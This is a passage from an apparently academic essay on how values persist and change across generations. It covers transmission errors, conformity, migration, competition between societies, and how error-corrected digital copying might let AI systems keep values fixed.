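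Copying errors can also accumulate without any tendency to return to a middle value. The archaeologists Jelmer Eerkens and Carl Lipo (2005) modelled this for artefacts such as stone points and pots. People can't reliably see differences in length smaller than about 3%, so even a careful copyist makes small mistakes without noticing, and the next copyist starts from the mistaken version. If each copy is typically off by 1.5% in a random direction, the typical departure from the original grows with the square root of the number of copies and reaches about 15% after a hundred. Separate lines of copyists drift apart, though their average stays near the original. Values have no length to misjudge, and neighbours will often object to a moral mistake when they wouldn't object to a slightly thick pot. The model therefore describes what happens when nothing corrects the errors, which may be uncommon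 for values.

### Errors that lead back to the same place

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly don't copy ideas. They take a few hints from someone else's words or behaviour and rebuild the idea using what they already know and find natural. Someone telling *Little Red Riding Hood* might forget the rescue from the wolf's belly, but a listener who senses that the story lacks an ending may well supply one. Such reconstructions tend towards certain forms, which Sperber calls cultural attractors. An attractor can keep a tradition stable even when every retelling is inaccurate, because the inaccuracies tend in the same direction.

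In *Defining and explaining culture*, Sperber and Claidière (2008) distinguish preservative processes, which keep what a person received, from constructive ones, which rebuild it. Plausible attractors among values, meaning the forms people tend to rebuild, include favouring one's own children and returning favours. On this view, if a commune tried to raise children without special ties to their parents, each generation would rebuild those ties, however clearly the founders explained their reasons.

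Supporters of attractors have used them to criticise models like Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (2002) accept three of the critics' premises: ideas in people's heads vary continuously rather than in distinct types, people transmit them very inaccurately, and learners reconstruct them under the pull of attractors. Henrich and Boyd deny that these premises rule out such models.

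One of their models concerns beliefs about the moon, which range from 0 (it has feelings) to 1 (it is a rock). Beliefs in between are awkward to think about, so learners shift them towards one of the extremes, which act as attractors. If this pull is strong, nearly everyone ends up close to 0 or 1, and the belief behaves like a choice between two distinct types. Even a weak tendency to learn from some people more than others can then decide which type wins.

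In another of their models, individuals learn very inaccurately but draw on several people and favour the most common view. To illustrate the effect, suppose there are two rival values and a learner misreads another person's value one time in five. The table starts with everyone holding the same value, and compares learners who copy one person with learners who look at five people and adopt the value most of them seem to hold.

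| Generation | Share holding the value if learners copy one person | Share if learners follow the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 68% | 91% |
| 3 | 61% | 89% |
| Long run | 50% | 85% |

Learners in both columns misread other people equally often. In the right-hand column, most of these errors never reach the next generation, because a learner has to misread several people at once to be misled. Conformity also filters out deliberate departures. A reformer's new value usually disappears as an error would, unless more than half the population comes to hold it, after which conformity spreads it. A society of conformists should therefore change its values rarely, but quite thoroughly when it does. Experiments are needed to test whether people follow majorities this closely on moral questions.

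### Chains of learners

The psychologists Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, made the idea of an attractor precise. They imagined a chain in which each person learns a language from the one before and then provides the examples from which the next person learns. Each learner begins with a prior, meaning a set of expectations about which languages are likely. After hearing examples *d*, the learner judges each possible language *h* by

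P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Learners consider a language more probable the better it explains the examples and the more likely it seemed beforehand. They then pick a language at random according to these probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that over many generations the chance of finding any given language in use comes to equal its prior probability, regardless of which language the chain began with.

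The same reasoning can apply to values. Suppose there are two possible norms, A and B, and every learner starts out thinking A is 70% likely. Each learner watches one elder do one thing, which reflects the elder's real norm 80% of the time. If everyone begins with A, the share holding it falls to 80%, 73% and then 71% over the next three generations. If everyone begins with B, the share holding A rises to 48%, 63% and then 68%. Both populations end at 70%. Clearer evidence delays this but doesn't change the end point. If the elders' behaviour is 99% reliable, it takes about fourteen generations to close half the gap.

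Laboratory volunteers behaved much as the theory predicts. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had volunteers learn how one quantity depends on another, and used each person's answers to teach the next. The chains of learners converged on the relationship people expect most readily, in which one quantity rises steadily with the other, even when the first learner had studied a quite different relationship.

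The mathematical result depends on its assumptions, however. If learners always choose the most probable option instead of picking at random, the outcome also depends on how much evidence each generation passes on, and a mild expectation can lead to near-unanimity. If each learner hears from many people instead of one, the population's starting point can permanently affect the outcome.

How imperfect transmission affects values depends heavily on where learners' expectations come from. *Model 16*, an online tutorial on transmission chains, allows these expectations to be innate, psychologically appealing or picked up from the surrounding culture. If they are innate, imperfect transmission pulls values back towards the same region whenever a ruler or prophet moves them away, so it has limited change as much as it has caused it. If learners absorb expectations from their culture, the region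 that values are pulled towards can move too. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes for moral values. But innate expectations would help explain why rulers find it hard to make unusual values last. Copying an AI model's weights exactly would remove that obstacle along with the transmission errors.

### How long values have lasted

Measuring how long values last requires evidence of what people valued centuries ago. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) uses such evidence to study antisemitism in Germany. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, many towns accused their Jewish residents of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while others did not. Hostility to Jews rose across the country again after defeat in the First World War, but only some places turned violent. The paper compares where violence occurred in the two periods, relying mainly on 325 towns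 with good evidence for both.

In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in German towns that had carried out pogroms during the Black Death as in towns that had not. The Nazi Party's vote share in 1928, when its campaign was strongly anti-Jewish, was 1.5 times as high in the towns with pogroms. Those towns also sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, saw more attacks on synagogues in 1938 and deported a larger proportion of their Jewish residents. The link remained after controlling for economic and geographical differences between towns, though it may reflect a general hostility to minorities rather than antisemitism in particular.

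This would be remarkable if parents were the only teachers. About 23 generations of 25 years separate the plague from the 1920s. If a fifth of the difference between two towns disappeared in each generation, as in the two-parent example, less than 1% of it would have remained. For half to survive, each generation would have had to preserve about 97% of it. Something besides ordinary parental teaching probably helped. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that it may have been passion plays that portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, demeaning sculptures of Jews in churches, and local festivals. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. Each generation learns from such a festival directly, so errors in what parents pass on don't build up.

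The link was weaker in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, in southern German cities that were more open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Most of the towns were small, with few newcomers and few marriages to outsiders. Towns partly kept their ranking from most to least hostile, but the general level of hostility could rise and fall a great deal over the same period.

Other economists doubt that such studies are strong evidence. Kelly's 2019 working paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, examined 27 studies that link the distant past to the present, and a later version with the same title, by Conley and Kelly (2024), tested 30. Neighbouring towns resemble each other, so data from 300 towns may provide far fewer than 300 independent observations. To show how misleading this can be, Conley and Kelly simulated 250 towns scattered over a square, with two unrelated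 characteristics that each varied smoothly across the map. A standard test that ignored geography found a significant link between the two in 38% of simulations, when it should have done so in about 5%.

They then reran one leading regression from each study, adding variables for broad geographical patterns and dividing each map into a few large regions, usually four, to judge how precise the estimates were. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The table gives *p*-values for the regressions that concern attitudes or social roles. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link.

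| Link between past and present | *p*-value, original method | *p*-value, Conley and Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Plague-era pogroms and the Nazi vote in 1928 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Unstable ancestral climate and attachment to tradition | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| Ancestral use of the plough and women's employment | below 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours in Africa | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Tricksters punished in folklore and trust today | 0.004 | 0.03 |

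The pogrom result held up better than most. A simpler correction for geography didn't affect it, and its p-value of 0.07 is close to the conventional threshold. But when Conley and Kelly estimated the link separately in each region and combined the estimates, they couldn't distinguish it from zero. Their test will miss some real effects, because with four regions an estimate has to be 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual two. They stress that an insignificant result doesn't show that history left no legacy, and that they aren't trying to disprove any single study. They reran only the regression on votes, not the ones on violence in the 1920s, synagogue attacks or deportations.

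The antisemitism study is therefore suggestive evidence that a hostile attitude can last for centuries in small, closed communities. It is poor evidence of how long values last in general, because researchers are more likely to write about legacies that survived than about the many that vanished.

Giuliano and Nunn (2020), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested an explanation from evolutionary anthropology for why some societies hold on to old ways more than others. Customs that worked for one generation are more likely to work for the next if the environment is stable, so respect for tradition should be more useful there. They measured how much the average temperature varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived with a more stable climate put more importance on tradition today and kept more of their customs. The pattern appeared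 across countries, ethnic groups and the descendants of immigrants.

Two checks have weakened this finding. In a replication, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) found several major inconsistencies between the published description of the analysis of individuals and its computer code. Giuliano and Nunn's published correction dealt with only some of them. When the replicators made the code match the description, they found a "more nuanced" relationship between climate and tradition. When Conley and Kelly reran the cross-country analysis, the result had a *p*-value of 0.28 with simple geographical controls and 0.07 with their fuller method. The theory may still be right, since the case for it doesn't rest only on temperature records.

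### Fixed texts, changing readings

Writing lets a society pass on words far more faithfully than parents pass on attitudes. The Great Isaiah Scroll, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, dates from about the second century BC, and the oldest complete manuscript of the Hebrew Bible from around AD 1008. Despite more than a thousand years of hand copying between them, their texts of Isaiah differ mostly in spelling and small points of wording.

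The values that people found in such texts changed much more. Exodus prescribes "eye for eye, tooth for tooth". By about AD 200, the rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, the first major written collection of Jewish oral law, required an offender to pay for the injury, the pain, the medical treatment, the lost work and the humiliation. They left the verse unchanged and regarded their reading as its true meaning.

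Baptists in the southern United States formed their own convention in 1845, largely because northern Baptists objected to appointing slaveholders as missionaries. Many southern ministers cited the Bible to defend slavery, while abolitionists cited it to argue against slavery. In 1995 the Southern Baptist Convention apologised for its role in defending slavery.

The same thing happens with constitutions on a shorter timescale. Since 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and that wording has not changed. In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated railway carriages were compatible with this clause. In 1954 it ruled that segregated public schools were not, and in 1967 it relied on the same clause to strike down bans on interracial marriage.

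Each American state has had two senators since 1789 because the Constitution's word "two" leaves readers little to interpret. But readers have to bring their own idea of equality to the phrase "equal protection," and judges who grew up at different times have brought different ones. A founder who wants a text to preserve values can write precise rules, which keep their meaning but cover only the situations the founder foresaw, or general principles, which cover new situations but leave the founder's successors to decide what they require.

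A fixed text can even be a source of change, because people can compare what an institution does now with what its founders wrote. Sixteenth-century Protestant reformers used scripture this way against practices the Catholic Church had developed over centuries, such as the sale of indulgences.

People who want to prevent reinterpretation have also tried to keep the method of reading constant. American originalists, for example, hold that judges should apply the Constitution according to its meaning when it was adopted. But originalists disagree about what that meaning was, and they have to teach their method to the next generation of judges, who may alter it or drop it. Readers change even when a text is preserved exactly, so the prospect of an AI interpreter that anyone could restore from its original weights matters a great deal to the argument about lock-in.

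## Migration and competition among societies

Contact with outsiders probably helped weaken long-standing antisemitism in Germany's trading cities and fast-growing towns. People who move take their values with them, and societies that meet can conquer, outgrow or imitate one another. Migration and competition partly work against each other, because competition can favour one society's norms over another's only while the norms differ, and migration tends to make societies more alike.

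### How migration closes a gap

Imagine two societies of equal size. In one of them 90% of people hold some value, and in the other only 10% do. Each generation a share *m* of each population moves to the other society, and nobody changes their mind. If *x* and *y* are the shares holding the value, then

x′ = (1 − m)x + my

y′ = (1 − m)y + mx

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

x′ − y′ = (1 − 2m)(x − y)

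So the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*m* every generation. If *m* is 5%, the gap of 80 points falls to 72 after one generation and halves in a little over six and a half generations, or about 165 years if a generation lasts 25 years. At 1% the halving takes 34 generations, and at 10% about three.

Both societies change a great deal in this model, but the average across the two stays at 50% throughout. Migration of this kind opens up each society's values while it shrinks the range of values in the world. (If one society is much larger than the other, the same number of migrants makes up a smaller share of it, and both end up close to where the larger one began.)

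People have always migrated, and if migration simply mixed populations, societies would be far more alike than they are. In *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, Mesoudi (2018) set out to explain why they still differ. He measured the differences with F_ST, a statistic geneticists use for the share of all variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every society has the same mix of values, and 1 if each society is uniform and unlike the others. On questions from the World Values Survey, it averages about 0.08.

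Mesoudi's model starts with five completely different societies. In each round, a fraction *m* of each society's people leave, enter a common pool and land in a society at random, which multiplies each society's distance from the world average by 1 − *m*. The differences nearly vanish within 30 rounds if a tenth of people move each round, and within 300 if one in a hundred do. Mesoudi treats a tenth as typical because people born abroad made up about 13% of the population of both Britain and the United States in 2015.

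### Newcomers who adopt local values

Migrants can change their values, though not their genes, and their children can change them further. Researchers call this acculturation. Mesoudi's review found that migrants rarely adopt their new country's whole outlook in one generation, and that their descendants often move about half the remaining distance in each generation. In one study of four generations of migrants to the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes to family, cooperation, morality, religion and government had moved at least halfway to the American norm by the second generation, and 23 had by the fourth.

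The pace of change varies a lot between traits. Second-generation British Bangladeshis had moved about halfway towards their neighbours in how collectivist they were, but they hardly differed from their parents in religiosity or contact with family. The American study found that attitudes to trust shifted more than family and moral values. So the values that matter most here are among the slowest to change, and newcomers can change the society they join through the values they keep.

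Partial acculturation slows the mixing, but the gap still shrinks towards zero. Suppose migrants move a fraction *c* of the way towards their hosts before they influence the next generation. The gap is then multiplied by 1 − 2*m*(1 − *c*) each generation. With *m* at 5% and *c* at one half, it takes between 13 and 14 generations to halve, about twice as long as without acculturation.

Differences between societies last only if something keeps pushing each society back towards its own majority. In Mesoudi's model this is conformity, the tendency to favour the majority view, which filters out imported values as well as copying errors. Suppose a learner observes ten people, of whom five hold one view, three another and two a third. A learner who copies at random adopts the most common view half the time, while a full conformist adopts it about 72% of the time.

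The simplest version has two values and learners who each observe three people. If a share *p*′ of a society holds the value after migrants have arrived, the share after everyone has learned is

p″ = p′ + a × p′(1 − p′)(2p′ − 1)

where *a* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. The last bracket is positive when the value has a majority and negative when it doesn't, so majorities grow and minorities shrink. The table shows where two societies settle if 5% of each population swaps places every generation and everyone in A, but nobody in B, holds the value at the start.

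| Strength of conformity (*a*) | Long-run share in society A | Long-run share in society B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% |

Differences between the societies survive when (1 − 2*m*)(1 + *a*/2) is greater than 1. At 5% migration, *a* must be above roughly 0.22. Below that threshold the societies slowly merge, and just above it they stay well apart. Since *a* can't exceed 1, no difference survives if more than a sixth of each population moves every generation.

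Conformity can preserve differences between societies under higher migration when learners observe more people. In Mesoudi's five-society model, strong conformity with larger samples preserves some differences even when 30% of people move each round, but samples of three do not. Above 50%, nothing in the model preserves them. Conformity also weakens when migrants learn mainly from other migrants and locals from other locals, because nobody then observes the majority they might conform to.

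Mesoudi concludes that real acculturation is easily strong enough to preserve traditions at present rates of migration. He rightly calls the comparison very loose, because a measured shift of 50% per generation isn't the same quantity as *a*, the conformity parameter in his model, and nobody has established that migrants learn by conforming at all. If he is broadly right, migration has changed the values of migrants and their descendants much more than those of the people they joined, except where newcomers arrived in overwhelming numbers or with overwhelming power, as Europeans did in the Americas.

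### People who choose where to go

Migrants mostly move to societies that are richer, safer and fairer than the ones they leave. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled this in "Voting with Your Feet" (2009). In their model, if newcomers assimilate, societies that attract people grow, and the norms that made them attractive spread. If local learning is strong enough to keep societies distinct, those norms become the most common but never completely replace the others. If migration overwhelms local learning, the result also depends on each society's initial size, so a good norm that starts in a small society may be displaced.

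A great deal hangs on the condition that newcomers assimilate. In a second model, Mesoudi considered a society of cooperators that attracts people who don't cooperate. Each cooperator pays a cost *c* to benefit everyone, and also pays a cost *u* for punishing defectors, who suffer a penalty *v*. Both punishment terms grow with the number of people on the other side. Cooperating then pays better than defecting only if the share of cooperators is above

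p* = (c + u) / (v + u)

With the values Mesoudi mostly uses (0.2, 0.1 and 0.5), this threshold is one half. Raising the penalty to 1.1 would lower it to a quarter, so effective courts and police make a cooperative society much harder to upset.

Mesoudi then let up to a tenth of the society turn over in each round, replaced cooperators with defectors, and had learners sample five people. With conformity at about 0.4, cooperation settled at a high level. At 0.3 it fell quickly, levelled off for a while and then collapsed. Once cooperators are a minority, conformity favors defection and speeds the collapse. The model is deliberately extreme, since every migrant arrives as a defector. Mesoudi cites a study of real corruption levels which found that migration in general had no effect, while migration from highly corrupt countries was followed by a small rise in corruption that faded with time.

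Migration can also change the society that people leave. In the late 1990s large numbers of Moldovans began going abroad to work, some to western Europe and others to Russia. In *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017), Barsbai and co-authors compared how Moldovan communities voted over the following decade. Communities with many emigrants in the West turned away from the Communist Party, which governed the country until 2009, while emigration to Russia had no such effect. The economists conclude that emigrants to the West helped bring down the government, probably because they passed on information and political attitudes to people at home.

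One concern is that places already tired of the Communists sent more people west. The suddenness of the wave and the contrast between destinations both weaken this concern, though neither removes it completely. Losing opponents of the Communists to emigration should, by itself, have raised the party's share of the vote, which also counts in the study's favour. If the finding is right, a country can take in values from abroad without receiving immigrants.

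### How one society's norms displace another's

In cultural group selection, norms spread because the groups that hold them survive, grow, conquer or are imitated more than others. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence for this. It focuses on why people cooperate with strangers, but the processes it describes apply to any value that affects how a group fares.

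Conquest is the most visible way values spread between societies. The victors may kill the losers, but they often absorb them. The Comanche, a people of the southern Great Plains, took captives whose families became Comanche within a generation or two. Richerson and colleagues give the Mongols and the Nuer of East Africa as other examples of conquerors who absorbed the people they defeated, and add that Christianity and Islam spread partly through military conquest.

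Population growth can spread a group's values without violence. The Hutterites, a communal Protestant group in North America, have large families and lose few members, so their way of life spreads even though they convert almost nobody. During the twentieth century, the relative sizes of American Protestant churches changed mainly because their birth rates differed, and less because of conversion.

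Societies also gain at one another's expense by attracting migrants, as in Boyd and Richerson's model, and when members of less successful societies copy them. British firms made the first synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century, but German firms hired university chemists, set up the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900. Governments, universities and companies in Britain and America later copied the German approach. Imitation may have mattered in politics too. Democracies have been replacing autocracies for two centuries, and one possible reason is that they tend to win their wars, partly because their leaders choose more carefully which wars to fight.

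The routes reinforce one another. A society that loses people to its neighbours becomes weaker in war, and its leaders gain a reason to adopt the neighbours' ways before anyone forces them to.

### How fast conquest works

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how fast the most violent of these processes works. They used ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea to work out roughly how often groups there disappeared, either because their members died or because they joined other groups. At those rates, a custom that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

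Those figures imply a large advantage. Suppose the share *q* of groups with the custom grows at the rate *sq*(1 − *q*), where *s* is its advantage per generation. Going from 10% of groups to 90% takes about 4.4/*s* generations. For that to happen within 20 to 40 generations (500 to 1,000 years), *s* must be between about 0.11 and 0.22. A group without the custom would have to do worse than its neighbours by more than a tenth in every generation, for centuries. Customs with smaller effects on survival would take thousands of years to spread, and other changes would probably overtake them first.

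Conquest among small groups is therefore too slow to explain most of the changes in values that historians record. American opinion on same-sex relations changed more in 45 years than warfare in New Guinea could have changed a custom in several centuries. Imitation and selective migration can work much faster, because a society can copy a neighbour without being destroyed. Richerson and colleagues regard the slow pace of change through conquest as consistent with the gradual growth in the size and complexity of societies over the last ten thousand years.

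### Why culture gives groups more to compete over than genes do

Biologists have long doubted that selection among groups matters much for genes, because migration makes neighbouring groups genetically alike. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, asked whether the same objection holds for culture. They used a condition that follows from the Price equation, a general formula for selection at several levels at once. A trait that is costly to individuals but good for their group can spread if

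group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

Cooperators gain little from belonging to a better group when all groups have similar shares of cooperators, and they still give something up by cooperating. When the shares differ a lot, cooperators mostly live among other cooperators.

Cultural differences between neighbouring groups that might compete were about ten times as large as genetic ones. At the average cultural F_ST of 0.08, a norm can spread if the group gains about 12 times what the individual loses by following it. At a tenth of that F_ST, roughly the genetic level, the group would have to gain about 124 times what the individual loses, and few sacrifices bring that large a gain.

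Conquest tends to preserve this difference between genes and culture. Bell and colleagues, quoted in MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups* (2009), note that successful groups often take in the members of failed ones. The two groups' genes then mix, which keeps neighbouring groups genetically similar. But the newcomers learn the winners' customs, so their own values can disappear even though their descendants survive.

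The cultural figures come from surveys of modern populations, mostly whole countries, and some of the differences in people's answers may reflect present income or security. Only differences that one generation passes to the next can accumulate through selection. If Nigerians and Swedes would answer alike after a decade of living under the same conditions, their F_ST overstates how much variation selection can act on. The evidence on migrants suggests that a good part of the difference is passed down, though little of it remains by the fourth generation.

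### War and large states

If competition shapes norms, large states should have appeared first where competition was fiercest. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tested this with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia. They divided the map into squares and placed a farming community in each square where farming was possible. Communities could fight and annex their neighbours, and large states could break apart. Each community had a set of institutions that were burdensome to maintain but helped large societies hold together. These institutions tended to decay unless war favoured the states that had them. Military techniques such as chariots and cavalry spread from the grasslands of central Eurasia, and fighting became more intense as they arrived.

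Turchin and colleagues compared the simulated states with a historical record of where large states existed between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation, but only 16% when they removed the spread of military techniques from it.

The drop from 65% to 16% is the stronger half of the result because it shows that the fit depended on where warfare was most intense, and that geography and farming alone couldn't produce it. But a simulation can match the map of states without having the right mechanism, and the record covers the size of states, not what people in them thought was right. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a later statistical test, found that how long a region had farmed mattered as well as its distance from the grasslands. Many of the same researchers carried out both studies.

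The connection to values is more speculative. Richerson and colleagues suggest that religions addressed to all of humanity, which began to appear around 500 BC, helped empires unite peoples who had little else in common, and so resist mounted invaders. If so, military pressure from outside helped extend moral rules to more people. Historians have other explanations for these religions, including trade, literacy and rising wealth, which this one doesn't rule out.

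### Objections to cultural group selection

Some evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and John Tooby, deny that culture passes from one generation to the next faithfully enough to evolve as genes do. On a strong version of this view, human nature is much the same everywhere and customs are responses to people's surroundings. A conquered people's values would then change because their circumstances had changed.

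Richerson and colleagues reply with evidence of cultural descent. A study of 47 traits in 277 African societies found that family and kinship customs closely followed a society's linguistic ancestry, while the division of labour between men and women was more often similar among neighbours who spoke unrelated languages. Local vegetation, used as a proxy for the environment, had a medium to low effect on most traits. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, add that cultural group selection depends on the same kinds of mechanisms that give cultures family trees. This answers the strong version of the objection, but it doesn't show whether competition among groups shaped the traits. Richerson and colleagues accept that descent is necessary but not sufficient.

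Other critics think that people's instincts to help relatives and return favours, which evolved in small bands, are enough to explain cooperation. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, are the hardest case for this view. An average Turkana cattle raid involves 315 men, most of whom aren't close relatives, and half of deaths among Turkana men come from fighting with other ethnic groups. No chief commands the raiders. Their peers punish cowardice and condemn anyone who raids another part of Turkana territory, even though the peers' own area would share the spoils.

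The Turkana case is good evidence that shared norms make large-scale warfare possible, but weaker evidence that those norms spread because groups without them lost. Neighbouring peoples raid in similar ways, so the Turkana and their rivals may differ little on the norm that selection is supposed to have favoured.

The philosopher Carlos Santana and co-authors (2016) raise the objection most relevant to values, which is that defeated or less successful groups usually adopt only some of the winners' culture, and competition between groups may not explain which parts. They use the example of religions that blend old and new beliefs. Sometimes the winners adopt the culture of the defeated. The Mongols conquered Persia in the thirteenth century, and in 1295 their ruler there, Ghazan, converted to Islam, the religion of the people his family had conquered. So it is safer to assume that conquest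 brings different values into contact and disrupts them than that it replaces the losers' values with the winners'.

Richerson and colleagues don't claim that their theory covers all cultural change, and they concede that nobody can yet say how much cultural group selection contributed compared with rival processes. This dispute matters less for the openness of values than for the origins of cooperation, because competition can change a society's values even if the winners' norms had little to do with why they won. The Spanish conquest transformed Mexican religion, and would have done so even if smallpox and steel weapons were the only reasons the Spanish won.

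### Closed societies that reopened

Societies that shut out foreigners and later let them back in show what happens without outside pressure. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, ended the wars, limited gun-making to licensed workshops and cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) cites Jared Diamond's account of how the country almost completely suppressed the use of guns. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm.

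Japan changed much more than its weapons. The shogunate fell in 1868, and within eight years the new government had introduced conscription and banned the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, from wearing swords in public. No foreign power had conquered Japan, but its leaders copied foreign armies, and then much else, because they feared what would happen if they didn't.

Diamond's version probably makes the shoguns' control sound too complete. Many villages kept guns to protect crops from animals, and a country at peace for two centuries had little military use for them. But the long peace fits the argument about competition quite well. Hereditary swordsmen could stay at the top of Japanese society for more than two hundred years partly because no rival army fought them.

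The Soviet Union faced armed rivals throughout its existence, so its rulers could never neglect its weapons, but comparison with other societies, rather than military weakness, undermined it. Caplan argues that party members lost faith in their system because they could see other societies that were obviously "richer and happier". Boris Yeltsin, then a rising politician, visited a supermarket in Houston in 1989 and later wrote that the crowded shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people.

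Yeltsin had already broken with the party leadership by then, and one man's memoir can't show what motivated thousands of officials. Soviet leaders had also known for decades that the West was richer, so the comparison alone can't explain why the system changed when it did. Caplan himself gives succession a larger role. Still, this kind of pressure can work even if only a few people feel it, as long as they are in charge. Ordinary Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, but diplomats, trade officials and senior party members could, and their values had the most influence on what the state did next.

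Japan's rulers responded to a threat from other states, and the Soviet elite responded to the example other states set. Neither could have arisen in a world with only one government, which is why arguments about lock-in put so much emphasis on competition.

### When competition narrows the range of values

Competition keeps a society's values changing, but it doesn't necessarily keep values varied across the world. Richerson and colleagues point out that conquest, imitation and selective migration all reduce the differences between groups. Variety therefore lasts only if something else replenishes it. If there were a hundred distinct societies, 5% of those remaining disappeared each generation and no new ones formed, about half would be gone after 14 generations.

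Societies come to hold different values for several reasons. Groups split and drift apart, and isolated groups develop new practices. Punishing deviants can make almost any norm stable once a group has settled on it, even one that benefits nobody, so groups that start with small accidental differences may end up with quite different moral rules. Groups in conflict also mark themselves off from each other by dialect, dress or religion, and children prefer to learn from people who speak as they do. Rivalry adds to the variety in this way because it gives people a motive to be unlike their neighbours and to ignore what migrants bring.

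Far more dye firms entered and left the business in Germany than in Britain, and as a result German firms tried a greater variety of practices. Competition encouraged experiments there because new competitors kept appearing and failures didn't destroy the industry. Similarly, competition among societies probably widens the range of values when there are many rivals, new ones can form easily, different conditions reward different ways of living, and no winner can absorb everyone else.

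Competition narrows the range of societies when one form of organisation wins almost everywhere, because the others disappear or copy it. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this happened in Europe, where territorial states displaced both empires and feudal lordships because they were better at raising money for war. Easy communication can have the same effect without fighting, because societies can all see and imitate the same few successful countries.

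Competition might itself stop values from changing. In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson describes two ways this could happen. A single immortal power could take over and prevent deviation, or many rivals could keep competing in a stable environment until the values best suited to winning became the most common. MacAskill worries about both. He expects unrestrained competition to favour ideologies that build the greatest military power and suppress the rest, and he has suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, modelled on laws against monopolies.

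Hanson replies that a body strong enough to enforce such rules would be more dangerous than the competition it restrained. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central regulator than if societies competed. Neither offers much evidence about how fast values would converge. The New Guinea figures don't settle the question, but they suggest that convergence by conquest alone among many small groups takes a very long time. A few large powers could converge sooner, particularly if each watched the others.

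Values influence which society wins only when the rivals are fairly evenly matched, since a small advantage in cohesion or fertility can't rescue a group that is far outnumbered or outgunned. Values also have to affect how well a group performs, as they do when soldiers fight harder for some causes than for others, or believers in some creeds have more children. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems could come to do the fighting and the work, and do both equally well whatever goals their owners gave them. Competition could then continue without favouring any particular set of values.

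## Exact copying and the absence of ageing in AI systems

If AI systems can work and fight equally well for any goal, competition no longer erodes goals. The systems' owners still have to keep their goals the same from one century to the next. No human institution has managed this, partly because each new person has to infer values from incomplete evidence. The argument that AI could do better starts with how computers store information.

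### Storage that repairs itself

A stray particle or a worn component can turn a 1 into a 0 in a storage device, and a model's weights consist of billions of such digits. Digital error correction stores data redundantly so that a machine can detect random faults and undo them. The simplest method keeps several copies of each digit and uses the majority value.

Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than any real device. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip:

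3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Copies of each digit | Chance that the majority is wrong after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 7 | 0.27% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

Each extra pair of copies removes about two-thirds of the remaining risk of losing the digit, so the risk falls exponentially as copies are added. The machine also has to repair the outvoted copies. If it restores all three copies to the majority value every year, the majority has about a 25% chance of going wrong at some point in ten years. If flipped copies stay flipped, the chance is 72%.

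Real memory is much more reliable. Ordinary computer memory has roughly 1.5 flips a day for every 100 billion bits. If three copies of a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) were kept and repaired once a day for a billion years, about two million bits would end up wrong. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about one in 10,000. These estimates assume that faults occur independently and that somebody keeps replacing the hardware.

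People who conform to the majority filter out errors in much the same way, but far less reliably, because the learners in the earlier example misread one person in five.

There are more efficient methods than simple repetition. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for long enough messages, a small fixed multiple of extra storage can make the error rate as low as desired. *AGI and Lock-in* extends the point to calculation. A computer can perform each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work then grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the repetitions each step needs.

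Exact copying requires data in discrete units. Small errors in the length of a pot build up over repeated copying because a pot can be any length. A memory cell has only two permitted states, so if its voltage sags a little below the level for a 1, the machine still reads a 1 and can write a full 1 back. Almost all AI systems today run on discrete numbers, and a digital machine can imitate a continuous process as closely as its owner wants.

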